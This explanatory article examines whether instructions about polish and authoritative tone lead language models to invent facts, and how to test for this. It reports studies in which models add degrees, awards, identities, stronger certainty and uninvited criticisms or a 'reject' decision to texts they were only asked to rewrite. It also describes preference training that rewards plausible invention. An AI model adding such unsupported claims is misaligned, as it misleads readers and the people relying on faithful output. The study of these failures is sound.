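# Do instructions about style and register make language models invent facts?

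## How an instruction about style can change the facts in a text

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Users often ask it to make the text sound polished, formal, confident or complete. These instructions concern only wording and tone, but the model may still add facts that nobody supplied.

Suppose a company wants a web page about its managers, and someone in personnel gives a model this three-line note:

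> Name: Joan Pritchard  
> Current job: regional logistics manager  
> Joined: 2016, I think

The model's instruction is to turn the note into a "polished, authoritative leadership biography". The draft below is an invented illustration, not the output of a real model:

> Joan Pritchard is a respected leader in regional logistics. Since joining the company in 2016, she has transformed its delivery network and achieved 40 per cent growth in annual volume. She holds a master's degree in supply chain management and received a national Logistics Leader of the Year award in 2021.

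### Three effects in one draft

The draft adds a degree, an award and a growth figure that are not in the note. These are unsupported additions, claims that neither the supplied source nor checkable knowledge supports. "Respected" and "transformed" are also additions, but they are vaguer and harder to check. The note did include the year of joining, but with "I think" attached, and the draft states the same year as fact. A busy reader has little reason to question the award, because it appears in a well-written sentence at the point where biographies usually mention one. The reader might look twice at the same false award in a clumsy draft.

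Added claims and greater certainty change what a text asserts, while smooth prose only makes an existing error harder to notice. An experiment in which people trust formal prose more than casual prose tests readers, so it cannot show that a request for formal prose made a model invent anything.

The closest real parallel to Pritchard's biography is a résumé experiment in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten synthetic résumés three times for each of two job descriptions. The prompt was an ordinary one that neither invited invention nor warned against it. Of the 60 rewrites, 58 contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8 problems per résumé. More than half of the problems were entirely new claims. The résumés omitted names for privacy, and in six cases the model made up an identity for the candidate.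 Some rewrites also dropped limiting words such as "basic" or "prototype", similar to the loss of "I think". The newer Claude Fable 5 invented no identities, but 18 of its 20 rewrites still contained unsupported claims.

Takano also measured how many of these errors a careful person catches. A single reviewer, who also wrote the paper, compared a separate batch of 60 rewrites with a list of the claims in each original résumé. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed 111 of 244 new claims and 10 of 22 dropped qualifiers. A visitor to a company web page would not have such a list to check against.

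The experiment cannot show whether style contributed to the invented qualifications, because Takano varied human review and warnings against invention but never the requested tone. Each rewrite also targeted a job description, which is a separate reason the model might invent qualifications.

The evidence on certainty comes closer to testing a style instruction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite one-sentence scientific findings, either as a plain paraphrase or in the style of a New York Times report. Another model then judged whether the source or the output expressed more certainty. In all five models, the news version changed the level of certainty, in either direction, more often than the paraphrase did. The share of outputs with changed certainty rose from 48% to 75% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but only from 38% to 44% for GPT-5.4 nano. Across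 the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one of several possible explanations for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

Summaries show a similar drift. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared model and human summaries of scientific texts and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. That comparison did not test the effect of the requested tone.

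The right vocabulary can hide a factual error. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses made-up answers from people who did not know the real ones. One answer, about a US retirement account, included a fictitious flat 15% tax on withdrawals, but every term in it came from financial regulation. Software that compares texts by their patterns of word use rates false answers like this one as close to the true answer. A reader who goes by vocabulary would find them just as hard to tell apart.

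### Register and genre

In the example instruction, "polished" and "authoritative" specify a register, while "leadership biography" names a genre. The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. Friends out walking say "I" and "you" a lot and ask questions because they are talking to each other. A news reporter uses such words less because the report addresses nobody in particular. Genre, for Biber and Conrad, concerns the conventional parts of a complete text, such as the way a letter begins and ends. They reserve "style" for the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, but people who write prompts use the word for all three.

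Changing the register of a text doesn't have to change the facts in it. "Joan Pritchard manages the company's regional logistics" is formal enough and adds nothing new. But a genre also calls for certain content. A leadership biography is expected to cover education, achievements and honours, and the note includes none of these. In practice, register and genre are hard to separate, because it is difficult to sound authoritative with only three facts.

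When a language model adds unsupported details to a reference letter, they tend to be stock phrases of the genre that reflect its gender stereotypes. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) examined letters that ChatGPT wrote for male and female candidates from the same biographical information. The women's letters added an "easygoing nature" and the men's added "natural talent", neither of which the biography supported. The study was about bias and did not compare one requested tone with another.

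### Faithful to the note, or true of the world

Writing Pritchard's biography is a source-bound task, in which every claim should come from the note. Asking the model who Joan Pritchard was, without giving it the note, would be an open task, in which the model draws on its training.

Early versions of ChatGPT were notorious for inventing facts in open-ended biographies. Harrison Dupré's *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications* reports that Jon Christian, an editor at the news site Futurism, asked the chatbot "Who is Jon Christian?" It got his profession right but invented several prestigious awards and a teaching post at Columbia. His question included no instruction about style. Models can evidently invent honours without one, so the word "authoritative" may not have caused the award in Pritchard's draft.

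What counts as an error depends on the task. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the supplied input from factuality, which is correctness about the world. Cossio also distinguishes output that contradicts the input from output that the input can neither support nor refute. A draft in which Pritchard joined in 2012 would contradict the note, but the award can't be checked against the note, which doesn't mention it.

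A draft can be factual without being faithful to its source, or the reverse. If Pritchard does hold a master's degree, the draft is true on that point but still unfaithful, because the model had no basis for the claim. A draft that repeats the note exactly is faithful but false if she joined in 2017 and the note is wrong.

When a task is based on a given source, faithfulness to that source is usually the more practical test, because the checker needs only the source, and a correct guess fails if the source doesn't support it. Takano's figures measure faithfulness. For an open task, the checker has to look for evidence elsewhere, which is slower and sometimes inconclusive. For both kinds of task, researchers commonly split a text into single claims and count how many are supported.

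### Why some writers prefer "confabulation"

When a language model invents facts, people usually call it hallucination, a term many researchers dislike. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences. They propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising the errors or intending to deceive. They concede that fewer people know this word.

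The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same choice. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and extends the term to output that diverges from the prompt or other input. The term therefore covers Pritchard's degree even if she has one. According to a footnote, some commenters complained that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine.

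The same complaint applies to "confabulation". *Confabulation* (2024) calls both terms anthropomorphising analogies borrowed from psychiatry. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and machine confabulation are alike in observable behaviour, mainly the filling of gaps, but that their underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

Researchers have not settled on terms, and two technical definitions of "confabulation" conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The example is a question about a cancer drug that a model answers correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors that persist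 through every rewording and sampling setting they try. Under their definition, the wrong answers about the drug would be a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes answers correctly. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred a third word, "fabrication".

People who write prompts need only the broad sense of the term, which is fluent output that states as fact something the model has no basis for.

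### From the instruction to the draft

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The text so far includes Pritchard's note, the instruction and the opening of the draft. Cossio points out that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure; the output is accurate when the probable continuation is also true. After the words "She holds a master's degree in", some subject has to follow, and supply chain management is a likely one for a logistics manager, whether or not she has the degree. The instruction can make a difference because "leadership biography" plausibly makes a sentence about degrees more probable than "list the facts in this note" would, though experiments are needed to show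 how much more.

A model trained only to continue text tends not to follow instructions, which is why Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, left such models out of their study of register. Developers therefore train the model further. In preference training, people compare outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Because this training rewards approval rather than truth, it may favour a fluent invention over an admission that information is missing. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, calls the resulting systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

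An instruction about style can come from someone other than the person who wants the text. Many applications use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application's builder writes and the software places before the user's message. Nieth and colleagues used one to tell a model that it was a participant on a creative writing forum, and gave the story idea in a separate user prompt. A system prompt like this can set a register by describing a situation, without using an adjective such as "formal".

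Some prompts that ask for a change in style also forbid changes to the facts. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) asked for résumé summaries that sounded "clearer and more polished". The system prompt instructed the model to keep the candidate's experience and qualifications the same, and the user prompt repeated this and banned new skills, roles, achievements and responsibilities. The researchers presumably added these rules because they thought a request for polish might otherwise change the facts. A company's template for staff biographies may ask for polish without including such rules.

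If the phrase "polished, authoritative leadership biography" is in a system prompt, Pritchard's colleague in personnel never sees it. The colleague pastes three lines into a form and receives a biography. Anyone who notices the award will probably suspect the model or the personnel file. The builder who wrote the phrase may never read the drafts, and would find nothing false in the prompt on rereading it, since the phrase does not mention facts. To connect the award with the word "authoritative", somebody would have to rerun the same note without that word more than once, because the same prompt can produce a different draft each time.

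## Testing whether a style instruction adds unsupported claims

To test whether a word like "authoritative" leads a model to invent awards, a tester needs many notes like Joan Pritchard's. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the style instruction and runs every note through both. The tester then splits each draft into single claims, checks every claim against the note, and compares the two drafts made from each note.

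### Changing only the style

The neutral prompt could be "Write a leadership biography in a neutral tone from this note", and the styled prompt could replace "neutral" with "polished, authoritative". Both name the same genre, so only the tone differs. Comparing the styled prompt with "List the facts in this note" would mix up the effects of style and genre. The model version, its settings, the system prompt and any warning against invention also have to be the same for both prompts. Adding a third prompt with no tone words would help show whether a difference comes from "neutral" discouraging additions or "authoritative" encouraging them.

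A style prompt can easily include an instruction about content. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) has a good method for varying style while keeping the source fixed, in which a model writes abstracts from a paper's methods and results in the voices of many different researchers. But the prompt for one of them, the "Methods-Obsessed Researcher", also forbids discussing broader impact. That rule would probably remove some unsupported claims about impact even if the tone had no effect.

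### Splitting drafts and checking claims

Each claim needs to be checked separately, because judging a whole draft, or even a whole sentence, is too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. One sentence in Pritchard's draft makes three claims: she joined in 2016, she transformed the delivery network, and annual volume grew by 40%. Only the joining date appears in the note, where it is qualified with "I think".

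Tests should label the loss of qualifiers such as "I think" separately from other errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined how models answer questions about documents for journalists and found that the models rarely invented facts or numbers. More often, they stated a quoted person's opinion as fact or made confident claims about a document's purpose and audience that had no basis in the text. These errors didn't fit the study's categories well, so many were labeled "miscellaneous". A tester who counts only invented facts would miss most of these errors.

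The tester also has to decide how much inference to allow, preferably before seeing any drafts. The annotation rules for image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count anything more specific than the image allows as an error. "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. By the same rule, a biography may describe Pritchard as working in logistics but not as working in Yorkshire.

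Splitting can introduce errors, so *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. The choice of method can also change the score substantially. In *DnDScore* (2024), the average score was 33.00% with the original FActScore method and 61.51% when the software first rewrote sentences to stand alone and then checked each claim in context. Both arms therefore need the same splitter and checker, and comparing scores from different studies makes little sense.

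### FActScore, SAFE and BAFE

Researchers have automated the splitting and checking, mostly for open tasks. FActScore starts from the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of a person with a Wikipedia page. A language model splits the answer into short statements, software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and another model uses them to mark each statement true or false. Min and colleagues also had people do this for three early systems, at a cost of $4 per biography. For each system, the best automatic variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Its verdicts on single statements were less reliable than its average scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

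*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses of FActScore. It checks statements against a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects true statements that appear only elsewhere. It also checks each statement alone, but "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked without knowing which film. A later method, SAFE, rewrites every statement so that it stands alone, drops irrelevant ones, and runs five Google searches for each of the rest. Checking an answer this way takes almost 29 minutes and costs $0.49.

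Zhao and colleagues' BAFE first checks an answer's statements against Wikipedia, as FActScore does. A model then rewrites only the statements that fail, so that each stands alone, and checks them against the results of one Google search. Each answer takes about seven minutes to check and costs about $0.07.

To compare the methods, three annotators with full internet access judged 786 statements from 18 biographies. BAFE's verdicts matched the majority of annotators on 89.31% of the statements, SAFE's on 84.48% and FActScore's on 69.97%. The comparison slightly disadvantages FActScore, which is designed to check only whether Wikipedia supports a statement. All three annotators agreed on only 685 of the 786 statements.

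These biographies averaged about 44 statements each, so an agreement rate of 89% leaves four or five disputed verdicts per biography. These have a limited effect on an average over hundreds of drafts. They matter much more if the tester wants to know which drafts contain no unsupported claims, because one false alarm is enough to misclassify a clean draft.

SAFE and BAFE would be the wrong tools for Pritchard's biography, however accurate they were, because they check claims against the web rather than the note. FActScore's definition is easier to adapt because it measures support from whatever source the tester chooses, so the tester can replace Wikipedia with the note and skip the search.

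### Three measures that can disagree

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A tester can also count the unsupported claims per draft, or the share of drafts with at least one. Suppose a model rewrites ten notes, somewhat longer than Pritchard's, under both instructions, with these made-up results:

| | Neutral | Styled |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in each draft | 5 | 12 |
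| Unsupported claims in all | 10, in five drafts | 18, in three drafts |
| Factual precision | 80% | 85% |
| Unsupported claims per draft | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Drafts with at least one | 50% | 30% |

The styled drafts have higher precision, and a smaller share of them contain invented claims, but they average more invented claims per draft. For a web page that nobody will check, the count per draft is probably the most relevant measure, because every invented claim gets published.

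Repetition can inflate precision, which is a problem for this test because polished prose often says the same thing in several ways. *Core* (2024) notes that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. If a draft invents an award for Pritchard but also mentions "a logistics manager", "a leader in logistics operations" and "a manager of regional distribution", those three supported claims make the false one count for less in the score.

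Very short drafts can also score well. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines precision with the number of supported claims in an answer, counted up to 32. On its long-answer questions, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65% and Claude 3 Sonnet 57%, but their combined scores were almost identical. In a source-bound test, the equivalent of that count is the share of the note's facts that appear in the draft.

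None of these measures distinguishes a serious invention from a trivial one. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they weight every claim equally, so an unsupported "respected" would count as much as a false degree. Counting invented names, dates, figures and qualifications separately is a simple fix.

### Inputs with no right answer

Added claims are hardest to check when they might be true. A tester can avoid this problem by asking questions that have no right answer, so that any concrete answer is an invention. Bang and colleagues made up names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names, and used a database to confirm that the results did not exist. They then asked models about them, for example about the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Across these names and a set of fictional businesses, events and products, GPT-4o treated 42% of the made-up things as real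 and Llama-3.1-405B 7%. The PhantomFill benchmark applies a similar idea to forms with unanswerable fields.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, gave nine models five increasingly forceful prompts about each of 800 synthetic images. The images show unreadable name badges, clocks without a readable time, and scenes missing an expected object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers 23% of the time with the mildest prompt and 42% with the most forceful. For Gemma-4-E4B-IT, the rate peaked at 13.5% in the middle of the range and fell almost to zero with the most forceful prompt.

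The inputs are well chosen, but the prompts differ in more than tone. For a badge, the mildest prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible, so it doesn't call for a name at all. The strongest demands the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation", which forbids the only honest answer. The three prompts in between make a fairer comparison. An automated audit passed only 717 of the 800 images, so the answer may have been available in some of the others. The paper also gives two different average rates for InternVL2.5-8B, 14.40% and 3.42%. Jiang and colleagues varied the tone of the request, but they never asked for an answer in a particular tone.

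The same method works for biographies. If the tester invents the employees and the company, nobody can confirm an added award online. The tester can also leave education and honours out of the notes, then search the biographies for "degree" and "award" to find many of the additions.

### Fifty notes under two instructions

Suppose a tester writes 50 such notes and has the model rewrite each one under both instructions. The tester then records only whether each draft contains at least one unsupported addition. These results are again hypothetical:

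| | Neutral draft clean | Neutral draft has additions |
|---|---|---|
| Styled draft clean | 24 | 4 |
| Styled draft has additions | 16 | 6 |

Unsupported claims appear in 22 of the 50 styled drafts (44%) and in 10 of the 50 neutral drafts (20%). But drafts vary from run to run, so the tester needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

The 30 pairs in which both drafts are clean or both have additions say nothing about which instruction is worse. That leaves 20 discordant pairs, in which only one draft has additions. If the style made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 20 tosses is

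(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0059.

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.012, so a gap this large would be rare if the instruction had no effect. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider the exact version too cautious and recommend subtracting the probability of the observed split, which gives about 0.007 here.

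The size of the effect remains uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference of 8 to 40 percentage points. Fifty notes are also too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so a null result would not prove the style harmless. In the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues calculated, detecting a difference of 25 points four times out of five required an average of 43 pairs, and a difference of 15 points required about 104. They warn against using these averages to plan a study.

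Running 50 pairs three times gives less evidence than running 150 pairs from different notes, because if one draft of a note has an error, the others are more likely to have one too. Repeated runs do let the tester measure how much drafts vary without any change of style, by counting the discordant pairs between two runs of the neutral prompt.

### Controlling for length

A request for an authoritative biography may simply produce a longer one, with more claims that could be invented. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being invented, a draft of 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one invention, and a draft of 30 claims has a 60% chance. The risk per claim may also rise with length. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the requested length, GPT-4o's factual precision fell as its answers grew longer.

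A third arm can separate the effect of style from the effect of length. Its prompt specifies a neutral tone and the same word count as the styled draft of the same note. Suppose 21 of the 50 long neutral drafts (42%) contain additions. Length would then account for nearly all of the gap between 20% and 44%. If only 11 (22%) contain additions, the words "polished, authoritative" would have an effect that length does not explain.

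Even if length explains the gap, the style instruction still caused the additions, because it made the responses longer. A company that only wants to know whether its template is safe can run just two arms. The third arm helps in choosing a remedy, because a word limit should help if length is the problem and will do little if it isn't.

### Checking the judge

Many testers leave the checking to another language model, known as a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors distort the result. In the 50-note test, the judge's sensitivity is the share of drafts with additions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean drafts that it passes. The share of drafts it flags is then

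true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the true shares of 44% and 20% would appear as 56% and 42%. The judge exaggerates both, and it shrinks the difference from 24 points to about 14. If the tester knows the two error rates, the formula can be solved for the true share:

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

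The correction goes wrong if the judge is more accurate on one style than on the other. For example, a judge might never flag a clean draft but catch 90% of the neutral drafts with additions and, because confident prose misleads it, only 40% of the styled ones. If 20% of the neutral drafts and 45% of the styled drafts had additions, it would flag 18% of the drafts in both arms, and the test would show no effect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was somewhat useful on one model's answers and barely better than chance on the other's. Applying one correction to both models' biology answers produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler compared models, not styles, but the same arithmetic applies, so the tester should measure the judge's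 errors separately in each arm.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that words of certainty or doubt influenced the verdicts of all five LLM judges. The judges more often chose a neutrally worded answer over one with words that strengthened its certainty. Judges are also less accurate on long texts. Bang and colleagues report that their judge was about 96% accurate on short answers, while their procedure for long answers matched human verdicts in only 76.8% of cases.

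Measuring a judge's errors takes many human verdicts. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and narrowing the uncertainty about a single share to a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 human verdicts. The 50-note test has only 100 drafts, so having people check them all would be less work.

Takano's human reviewer missed nearly half of the new claims, and annotators tend to overlook errors in assertive text. It should help to have two people check each claim, and to show them the claims one at a time, in random order, without saying which prompt produced them.

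### Abstentions, wordings and models

A model that declines to answer makes no false claims, and FActScore leaves those responses out of its average. An instruction that makes a model decline more often can therefore appear to improve accuracy. On short factual questions from Bang and colleagues, all answerable from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong in 27% of the answers it gave and GPT-4o in 45%. But Llama declined 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama answered 32% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 53%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the number of claims alongside the score. In a biography test, a draft that consists mostly of placeholders should also have its own category, since it avoids invented facts but may not be what the user wanted.

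To draw conclusions about authoritative prose in general, a tester needs several wordings of the style instruction, such as "polished, authoritative", "in the voice of a senior executive" and "confident and professional", and should report the result for each separately. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models impossible programming requests, many of which involved software packages that do not exist. The choice of request accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 15%. The requests differed in subject as well as wording, so the 34% does not measure the effect of wording alone, but it is a good reason to test more than one prompt.

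A result for one model also doesn't carry over to another. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, asking for a news style affected certainty much more in one model than in another. A company that switches models after testing its biography template will have to run the fifty notes again.

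## Requests to polish or rewrite a supplied text

Models sometimes add claims when asked to polish a finished text, and how often they do depends partly on what else is in the prompt. Polishing should be the safest style instruction, because the user has already decided what to say and the model only has to fix the grammar and smooth the sentences. Every claim should come from the draft, so adding one is an error even if it is true.

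### Polishing peer reviews

Some scientific conferences let the researchers who review submitted papers polish their reviews with a language model, but forbid them to let the model supply the content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that detects AI-written text can enforce this rule. They needed reviews that a model had only polished, so they took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the grammar, flow and clarity. Some of the polished reviews made points that the reviewer had never made.

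In one case, a model asked to rewrite a short review added new criticisms and a "reject" decision. A reviewer who submitted the result without rereading it would have accidentally recommended rejecting the paper.

Saha and colleagues traced the additions to prompts that attached the paper under review, did not tell the model to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. They then compared four polishing strategies. The loosest had all three of these features, and each stricter one removed one more. They discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

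A judge model, Gemini, checked whether each polished review contained technical information that the original lacked. Such additions were more common under the looser strategies. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled around 20% of the reviews from looser prompts as fully AI-generated, compared with about 3% of those polished with every safeguard. These percentages measure apparent authorship, not how many reviews gained new points.

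To check Gemini's judgments, annotators agreed on a verdict for each of 50 pairs of reviews, and Gemini matched 88% of them. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The 88% figure also doesn't separate missed additions from false alarms. If Gemini wrongly flagged 12% of faithful reviews, a strategy that never added content would still appear to add it in 12% of reviews. Comparisons between the four strategies are more reliable than the percentage for any one of them, because Gemini judged them all, but they could still be wrong if Gemini makes more mistakes on longer reviews.

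The safeguards were also cumulative, so the experiment can't show what each one does alone. For example, removing the manuscript might make little difference if the prompt already forbids new content. Testing all eight combinations of the three features would separate their effects. The length filter also differs from the other two safeguards because it removes long reviews from the sample without changing how the model writes.

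### How a request about grammar turns into one about content

A reviewer who asks a model to polish a review may attach the manuscript just to help the model get the terminology right. The prompt then contains the paper's methods, results and limitations as well as the reviewer's remarks. This gives the model plenty of material for new criticisms, and a further criticism is a likely continuation of a review.

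A request to make a text clearer is ambiguous if it doesn't also say to preserve the content. If a reviewer writes "The experiments are weak," a copy-editor would leave the sentence alone or ask what it means. A model could make it clearer by adding that the paper lacks a comparison with a particular method, which is a criticism the reviewer didn't make.

Saha and colleagues found that models tended to treat a word limit as a target length, so a short draft with a generous limit became a longer review. If a reviewer pastes in 150 words and allows 400, the model may add up to 250 words. Some of these can be padding, but it is hard to pad a technical review without saying anything technical. Length also affects accuracy when a model writes from its own knowledge, but here the draft is already finished and the limit is the only reason to lengthen it.

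The same study also tested open requests for expansion. The researchers had a model reduce human reviews to their key points, which averaged 163 words. Models given these points and the paper then expanded the points into reviews averaging 679 words. Saha and colleagues count this as a breach of the polishing rule, though a reviewer might call it turning notes into prose.

The same features can appear in ordinary office work. Suppose someone asks for Joan Pritchard's three-line note to be "polished, up to 300 words" and attaches the company's annual report for background. The request gives the model a target length and a source of extra claims. The model could then credit Pritchard with growth figures that are real but belong to the whole company.

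### True of the paper, but not the reviewer's opinion

If the paper lacks an important comparison, a model with access to the manuscript can accurately add that criticism to the review, and a fact-checker who reads the paper will find nothing wrong. But the review is supposed to report what the reviewer thinks, so the added criticism is, in the terms used for Pritchard's biography, factual but unfaithful to the source.

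Conferences ask several reviewers for independent opinions on a paper. If three reviewers each ask a model to polish their review with the paper attached, the model could add the same objection to all three, and the organisers would mistake this for independent agreement. Saha and colleagues did not test for this, and a judge that compares each polished review only with its own original would not detect the repetition.

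Polishing sometimes changed the meaning of a review even with the safeguards. Saha and colleagues manually checked the safeguarded reviews that the commercial detectors flagged as AI-written and found no new technical content. They print two passages to show that the differences lie in vocabulary and sentence structure. In the first, the reviewer called the results surprising, mentioned that other reviewers saw promise in the work, and recommended acceptance. The polished version omits the other reviewers and recommends acceptance "given the novelty of the findings", although the original passage doesn't mention novelty. In the second, the reviewer wrote that the paper's authors "pretend to construct a new theory" and called the result "naive handwaving". The polished version is more polite and drops the accusation of pretence, saying that they "seem to be relying on unsubstantiated claims".

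Changes like these would pass the judge's test, which covers only technical information, even though they alter the reviewer's reasons and how harsh the criticism is. To catch them, a tester needs a separate question about opinions and attributions.

The machine learning conference ICLR, in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, requires reviewers who edit with a language model to submit their own unedited assessment along with the polished one. It also suggests skipping the model and submitting just the original. Anyone who doubts a criticism in the polished version can then check the original to see whether the reviewer made it.

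*Judging a Review by its Cover* tests whether automatic measures of review quality reward fluent writing, using 4,044 rewrites of 674 reviews. It describes all of the rewrites as meaning-preserving. The comparison depends on that, because an added criticism could also raise a review's score. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that a careful prompt can produce rewrites that preserve meaning, but also that researchers should check for additions before attributing a change in score to style.

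Throughout their experiment, Saha and colleagues asked for better grammar and clarity. Their results show that a model can add content even when the user doesn't ask for a change of register, but they didn't test the effect of asking for a more authoritative or impressive review.

### Improving an argument

"Improve this argument" is a broader request than "correct the grammar", because better evidence would also improve an argument. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve the arguments in student essays, successive revisions of essays, and very short argumentative texts in English and German. They compared the results with the originals on 57 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and persuasiveness. Their most detailed analysis used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with three example revisions in the prompt.

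Huber and Niklaus also compared ten of Llama's rewrites from each dataset with the originals. When the original cited references, the model sometimes invented more. They attribute this to the model imitating the original's style, since it also copied other peculiarities of the texts. They don't report how many rewrites contained invented references, so the error rate can't be compared with those in the other studies.

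A model may add facts to a draft because it is imitating the draft's pattern, even when it doesn't have the facts needed to continue it. An essay with two citations might gain a third, and a biography that lists one award might be more likely to gain another than a biography that lists none. This would be a different problem from the polished reviews, where the extra material came from an attached paper. It could also happen without a request for an "academic" tone if the draft already has one.

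Llama 3.1 rarely added whole sentences, averaging between 0.05 and 0.47 per text depending on the dataset. It mostly merged existing sentences, between three and eight times per text in the longer essays. Across the models, the longer texts became 5% to 37% shorter on average. Only the very short texts grew, by about 40%, and Huber and Niklaus suspect that the models were adding detail to them.

But a count of new sentences can miss new claims. Llama 3.1 also used many more appositional modifiers, phrases that add information about a noun, such as "a leading expert" in "Joan Pritchard, a leading expert, joined in 2016". A model that merges two sentences can insert such a phrase while making the text shorter. The measurements do not show how many of these phrases were unsupported and how many were moved from elsewhere in the text. Finding out would require comparing the claims one by one,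 as in the tests for Pritchard's biography.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that the rewriting left the meaning unchanged. Their automatic measures of meaning cover features such as sentiment, grammatical quality and how sentences relate to one another, and an essay with a made-up citation could score well on all of them. The manual reading is therefore better evidence about invention, even though it covered far fewer texts.

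The model kept at least one doubtful claim without explaining it. An essay on self-driving cars suggested that confusing GPS data could send a car down a flight of stairs. Improving the prose around a weak claim makes the text more convincing without making the claim better supported. In a separate blind comparison, two reviewers had to choose the better text but not check references. They preferred the improved version 79% of the time on average.

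### Changing a claim by leaving words out

Most of the errors so far involve new words, but a rewrite can also make an unsupported claim by removing words. Suppose a scientific abstract reads, "In a trial with 60 adults, the drug reduced pain after surgery." If a summary shortens this to "The drug reduces pain", every word has a counterpart in the source, but the claim now covers all patients and all kinds of pain. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model and human summaries and found that the models' were much more likely to contain broad generalisations of this kind.

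Journalists face a similar problem with attribution. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents and cites them. The researchers collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, including news articles, court filings and academic papers. They wrote five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for details from particular court cases. Each tool answered the questions using 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could not take more than 100. One researcher checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence.

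Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, although the paper seems to swap the numbers of answers for ChatGPT and Gemini. Faulty answers tended to contain several errors, with an average of four for Gemini. The percentages imply about 36 errors in total. The researchers rated half of them as moderate and five as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the cited document.

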